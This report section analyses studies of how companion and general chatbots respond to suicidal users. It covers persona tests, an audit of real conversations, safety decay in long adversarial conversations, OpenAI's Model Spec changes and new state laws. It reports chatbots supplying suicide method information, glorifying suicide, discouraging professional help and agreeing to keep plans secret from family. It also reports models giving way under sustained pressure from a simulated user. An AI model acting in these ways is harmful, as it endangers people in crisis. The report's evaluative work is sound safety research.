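### Companion and general chatbots compared

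Unlike the preceding studies, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion chatbots, using a test called MIRROR-Eval. Most of its authors work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team wrote six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal ideation and one with suicidal planning. A language model played the personas in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations took place through the products' public interfaces, so any safeguards the companies had added were in place.

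Four of the eight set-ups were companion chatbots, namely Replika and three Character.AI characters billed as a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". The other four were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, such as romanticising death, discouraging professional help or supplying method information.

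The companion chatbots averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. Grok averaged 12.0, about the same as Replika. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude 1.4, although each had at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half its conversations. A chatbot could recognise the danger and still reply harmfully. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained five or more harmful behaviours.

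Method information appeared almost entirely at the planning stage. The following rates come from 60 conversations per product at each stage:

| Chatbot | Method information per 100 conversations, ideation | Method information per 100 conversations, planning |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, friend | 0 | 130 |
| Character.AI, therapist | 0 | 88 |
| Character.AI, bully | 3 | 75 |
| Replika | 0 | 63 |
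| Grok 4.3 | 5 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The companions averaged about 1 flagged behaviour per 100 conversations at the ideation stage and 89 at the planning stage, and the general chatbots averaged about 2 and 14. One conversation can contain several flagged behaviours, which is how the friend character exceeds 100, so the share of conversations affected must be lower. At the planning stage, 170 of the 240 companion conversations contained method information, glorification of suicide or encouragement to go further with a plan, and about 58 contained all three. So between 24% and 71% of them contained method information.

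The low figures at the ideation stage are weak evidence about the safeguards, because a persona without a plan has less reason to bring up methods. The rise at the planning stage is more informative, because general chatbots tested with the same personas mostly withheld method information. The friendliest of the Character.AI characters supplied method information most often, and the bully supplied less than the therapist. This is consistent with the worry that a companion's warmth and tendency to stay in character weaken its safeguards. Only 18% of companion conversations at the planning stage included a crisis referral, compared with 97% for the general chatbots.

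GPT-5.5's result of zero failures is also uncertain, because a chatbot that shows no failures in 60 conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5%. A failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations would probably not appear in a test of that size.

### How far to trust personas and LLM judges

Simulated users are easier to study than real ones, but they behave differently. A simulated user follows a written profile, whereas a person in crisis may hint, joke, leave for two days or change the subject. Stamatis and colleagues cite research showing that simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable. If so, a persona may go along with a companion's romantic talk about death where a real person would object, which would inflate the count. It may also disclose its plans more plainly than people do, which would make the risk easier for a chatbot to spot. These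 errors would bias the results in opposite directions, and no one has measured how large they are.

The judge is another weak point in MIRROR-Eval. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours and largely agreed, but they did not check the judge's labels on the conversations. Among the harmful behaviours, they disagreed most about "substituting professional care", which only four of the six accepted. That behaviour also rose most among companions between ideation and planning, from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation. Method information had a clearer definition, so its figures are probably more reliable. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour some developers' models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both come from OpenAI, but Claude scored better than GPT-5.5 overall, so favouritism cannot explain the whole ranking.

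All six personas live in Singapore, and some use Singlish, the local variety of English, which models trained mainly on American and European text may misinterpret. The "companion apps" category covers only two products, and Character.AI supplied three-quarters of its conversations. The results don't show how Nomi would have behaved.

### An audit of real conversations

In the second half of their study, Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. They mainly checked whether users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm received crisis resources.

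Ash has two safeguards that can supply crisis resources. The chat model can give a hotline number in its reply, and a separate classifier can display a banner. To look for cases the classifier had missed, an LLM judge checked each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed those that only the judge had flagged. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations. The chat model had provided crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three users, who had all discussed self-harm, received none. Real users also wrote in ways that a test designer might not anticipate. One had invented a private code for self-harm, which the chat model recognized but the classifier missed.

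The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 in 800. The 800 are all the conversations the judge flagged, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 that the classifier had already caught. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.75%.

Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated labels. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and all six users had received crisis resources. The paper concludes that failures probably affect fewer than 0.5% of all conversations. But 99% of the sample involved no risk, so Ash had no opportunity to fail in those conversations. For people at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%. The LLM judge found all six cases in this sample but also flagged five harmless conversations, so almost half its flags were wrong.

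The audit tested only Ash, so even a much larger sample would not show how ChatGPT or Character.AI respond. Slingshot AI trained Ash on psychotherapy data and gave it safeguards for conversations about mental health, which its users expect to have. Someone using ChatGPT may start with homework questions and express despair months later, and someone using Character.AI may disclose a plan to hurt themselves inside a story. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who declined. It also did not measure how often Ash supplied method information, which a reply can contain even when it includes a hotline number. A comparable audit of ChatGPT or Character.AI would need access to their users' conversations, which the companies hold.

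## Long conversations, refusal and what the companies changed

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how many messages it takes.

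### Why safeguards weaken

A language model processes the whole conversation up to that point as one text and produces a continuation. Its training makes some continuations more likely than others. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety training uses short examples, often a single harmful request. A conversation of a hundred messages bears little resemblance to those examples, so the training may have less effect on the model's replies.

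A chatbot's own earlier replies may add to the problem. If it agrees at message 20 to keep a user's plans from their family, it still reads that agreement at message 60, and going along with the user again fits the conversation better than suddenly refusing. Models also attend unevenly to long texts, so what a user disclosed near the beginning may lose its influence.

Salmani and Lewis measured the decline in three models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model a harmful request, then had a second copy of the model play a user who kept pursuing it. Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. In the shorter experiment, they explored every branch of a conversation tree up to message 11, counting both sides' messages after the opening prompt. In the longer one, they ran 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and prompt, up to message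 101.

| Model and subject of the request | Safe at first reply | Safe at message 11 | Safe at message 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

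Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline had happened by message 11, the chatbot's sixth reply. Single-prompt tests can therefore stop being a good guide to a conversation long before it has lasted for months. Edelson PC made a related criticism of OpenAI in the Raine complaint, inferring from a later safety report that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts.

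By Llama Guard's labels, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with the model's earlier concessions influencing its later replies. But a user can pursue the original aim with a follow-up question that looks harmless, and Salmani and Lewis did not separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repetition and accumulated text.

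The percentages don't apply to suicidal users of ChatGPT. The simulated user never gave up, whereas someone in crisis may waver, change the subject or ask for help. Neither prompt concerned suicide, a subject developers specifically train models to handle. The researchers also tested the models without the separate filters that a commercial product adds, and relied on one automated judge. The experiment shows that a model can reply safely at first and unsafely after sustained pressure, which makes OpenAI's admission easier to believe. It doesn't show how often this happens in conversations about suicide.

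### OpenAI's safety notes

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them in rare, high-risk situations. The system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation.

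The notes supply context that a new chat would otherwise lack. They are less obviously useful when the disclosure is already in the conversation and the model goes along with the user anyway. In that case, any improvement probably has to come from training.

OpenAI reported that safe-response performance on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. These were internal tests of deliberately difficult cases, and the company published no starting rates. Three invented starting rates show how much that leaves open:

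| Safe replies before | Safe replies after a 50% gain | Unsafe replies remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

All three rows show a 50% improvement, but the remaining failure rate is seven times as high in the first row as in the last. If OpenAI meant a 50% relative increase in safe replies, at most about 67% of replies in the long-conversation test were safe before the update, because a higher starting rate would have risen above 100%. At least a third were therefore unsafe. By the same reasoning, at least 28% were unsafe in the test across conversations. If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe replies fell by half, any starting rate is possible.

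The company has published more informative figures before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's August version with an update from 3 October. In the category for self-harm intent, the August version scored 0.874 and the update scored 0.933. This change could be described as a 7% increase in acceptable replies or a 47% cut in failures, but with both scores, readers can see that about one reply in 15 still failed. The tests were harder than ordinary use, so the failure rate does not describe average conversations.

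Other claims of improvement have also lacked a starting figure. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that experts found 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. heise's *ChatGPT* questions why OpenAI chose the older model for that comparison when it had compared two versions of GPT-5 elsewhere. Outside researchers may be able to check more of these claims with MentalHealthBench, an open test of realistic conversations that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts and announced in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

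### What OpenAI's rules required

The Raines also blame the rules that OpenAI wrote for its models. According to Edelson PC, guidelines in force from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm with a line such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, in which it told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. The family alleges that the company loosened the rules again in February 2025 by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asking only for extra care.

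OpenAI did instruct its models to stay in the conversation, and it strengthened that instruction in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which said the model "should never change or quit the conversation". In an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company presented the revision as a commitment to customisation and intellectual freedom that kept guardrails against real harm.

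The allegation about outright refusal is weaker. The passage the complaint quotes from the 2022 guidelines is about content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Some requests for method information would probably fit that description, but a user who writes that they want to die isn't asking for such content. OpenAI says it began training its models to respond to such users with supportive language in early 2023, more than a year before the alleged switch.

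The date of the first Model Spec is weaker evidence than the complaint suggests, because it does not establish that GPT-4o's behaviour changed that week. OpenAI called the document, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a first draft and said that it had "not yet used" it in that form, although parts drew on existing training guidance. The draft also did not clearly permit method information. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treats the draft's rule against hazardous information as covering information that enables self-harm.

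OpenAI's February 2025 revision of its Model Spec kept the prohibition but moved it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate rule, outside the user-level rules that include the instruction to stay in the conversation. The complaint concedes that the revised document said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Supplying method information would have broken that rule. By the family's own timeline, ChatGPT was already giving Adam such information in January, so the February revision cannot explain how it began.

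The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for "refusal or safe completion" in response to harmful instructions, where the February version had "refusal or extra caution". OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new part on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of the user, which fits the approach behind the safety notes. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them practically similar overall. That makes a return to blanket refusal unlikely, though the comparison was not specifically about self-harm.

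One part of the family's argument still holds after this check. Edelson PC argues that a ban on enabling self-harm was little use when OpenAI had also instructed the model to keep talking while its safeguards weakened. Rewording the ban would not solve that problem, because an instruction never to leave can keep a user in long conversations, where the safeguards are least reliable.

### Refusing the information or refusing the person

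The complaint treats a return to outright refusal as the obvious remedy, but a blanket rule can lead a chatbot to refuse both to supply method information and to engage with the person who asked. The February 2025 rules separated the two. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user discloses self-hatred and asks for help with dangerous dieting. The approved reply withholds the instructions but acknowledges the distress and offers to talk about alternatives. In another, a user discloses suicidal thoughts, and the examples of bad replies include one that changes the subject and one that says little more than that the chatbot is not a therapist and the user should call a hotline.

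Clinicians disagree about that last kind of reply. According to Edelson PC, a group of them published an open letter in September 2025 asking that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and cannot give them the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or 988. OpenAI had listed a similar reply as a violation.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model withdraws from people who disclose suicide risk. The team, led from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, and the participants rated the replies of OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model.

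The model almost always expressed empathy, but only 14% of its 829 replies invited the person to keep talking about the problem. Invitations became rarer as disclosures accumulated. When the latest message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% after seven such exchanges. The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk over the same conversations, so a growing failure to notice the risk did not cause the decline in invitations.

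Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because people who turn to a chatbot for fear of stigma may experience withdrawal as rejection. They also cite research finding that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Still, a reply without an invitation is much milder than a refusal, and the user can write again. The study covered one model and did not measure what happened to anyone who received such replies. Every message added a risk factor, so the study could not separate the effect of the risks from the effect of the conversation's length.

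Getting a model to engage more does not necessarily make its replies safer. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of telling eight models that a post expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm. On Reddit posts, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B declined to engage from 12.9% to 1.2%, but raised the share of its replies with a risky feature from 55.5% to 71.8%. Risk rose significantly in four of the eight models on those posts and fell significantly in none. Some models became less inattentive but gave inaccurate information instead, including irrelevant or untrustworthy support resources.

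The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It told the models to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person reach support. On its own, it significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With the labels added, it did so in all 24, and at most 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts still had a risky feature. An automated judge scored the replies, and each reply was to a single post, so the results don't show that the protocol would work in a long conversation.

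Neither study supports giving out method information. The participants in the UL study disclosed risk factors, and Goel and colleagues studied disclosures rather than requests for instructions. They say firm boundaries may be warranted for such requests. Together the studies are evidence against restoring a rule that ends the discussion whenever a user mentions suicide. The more defensible rule is to keep refusing the information, however long the conversation lasts, while continuing to respond to the person. This is harder to carry out than a flat refusal, because the safeguard can fail at every further reply. A separate classifier that judges the whole conversation could help, since the model's earlier concessions need not affect it as they affect the model.

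### Product changes

Most of OpenAI's other changes concern teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, then turn off memory or set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Parents may also receive an alert when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The Raines' lawyers called the controls superficial because a teenager can open an account without a parent and families have to find and turn on the settings. OpenAI's document does not include figures for how many families use the controls or how many serious cases the alerts miss.

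Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have not set up any controls. The system estimates whether a user is under 18, and when it is unsure, ChatGPT defaults to the more protected version. Dataconomy's *New ChatGPT rules target self harm and sexual role play* (2025) described it as in the early stages of implementation that December. The same month, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes existing safeguards that require the model to take extra care with suicide, self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

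In the first outside assessment of the resulting product, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk in October 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas. The rating covers the whole product, so it does not give a failure rate for method information. For adults, the main addition was the May 2026 trusted contact feature. OpenAI's announcement included no evidence that the feature had prevented harm.

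In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. If the age checks work, this keeps minors out of the kind of conversations at issue in the Setzer case. It does not protect adults or change how the characters reply. MIRROR-Eval tested the service after the restriction took effect and found that the characters still frequently gave method information at the planning stage.

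### The companion chatbot laws

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

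California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses method information more directly because it regulates what the chatbot produces. An operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs, so it may also cover some general chatbots.

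These duties matter particularly for Nomi, whose developer had dismissed a filter as censorship. Nomi now needs a protocol for suicidal users if it is to serve users in either state. The tests with simulated users did not include Nomi, so they don't show whether its replies have improved since Nowatzki's screenshots.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report annually how many crisis referrals they issued. A rising count could mean a chatbot is detecting more of the users at risk, or that more people at risk are using it. The count also leaves out at-risk users the chatbot missed, and a user who received both a referral and method information would be counted only as a referral.
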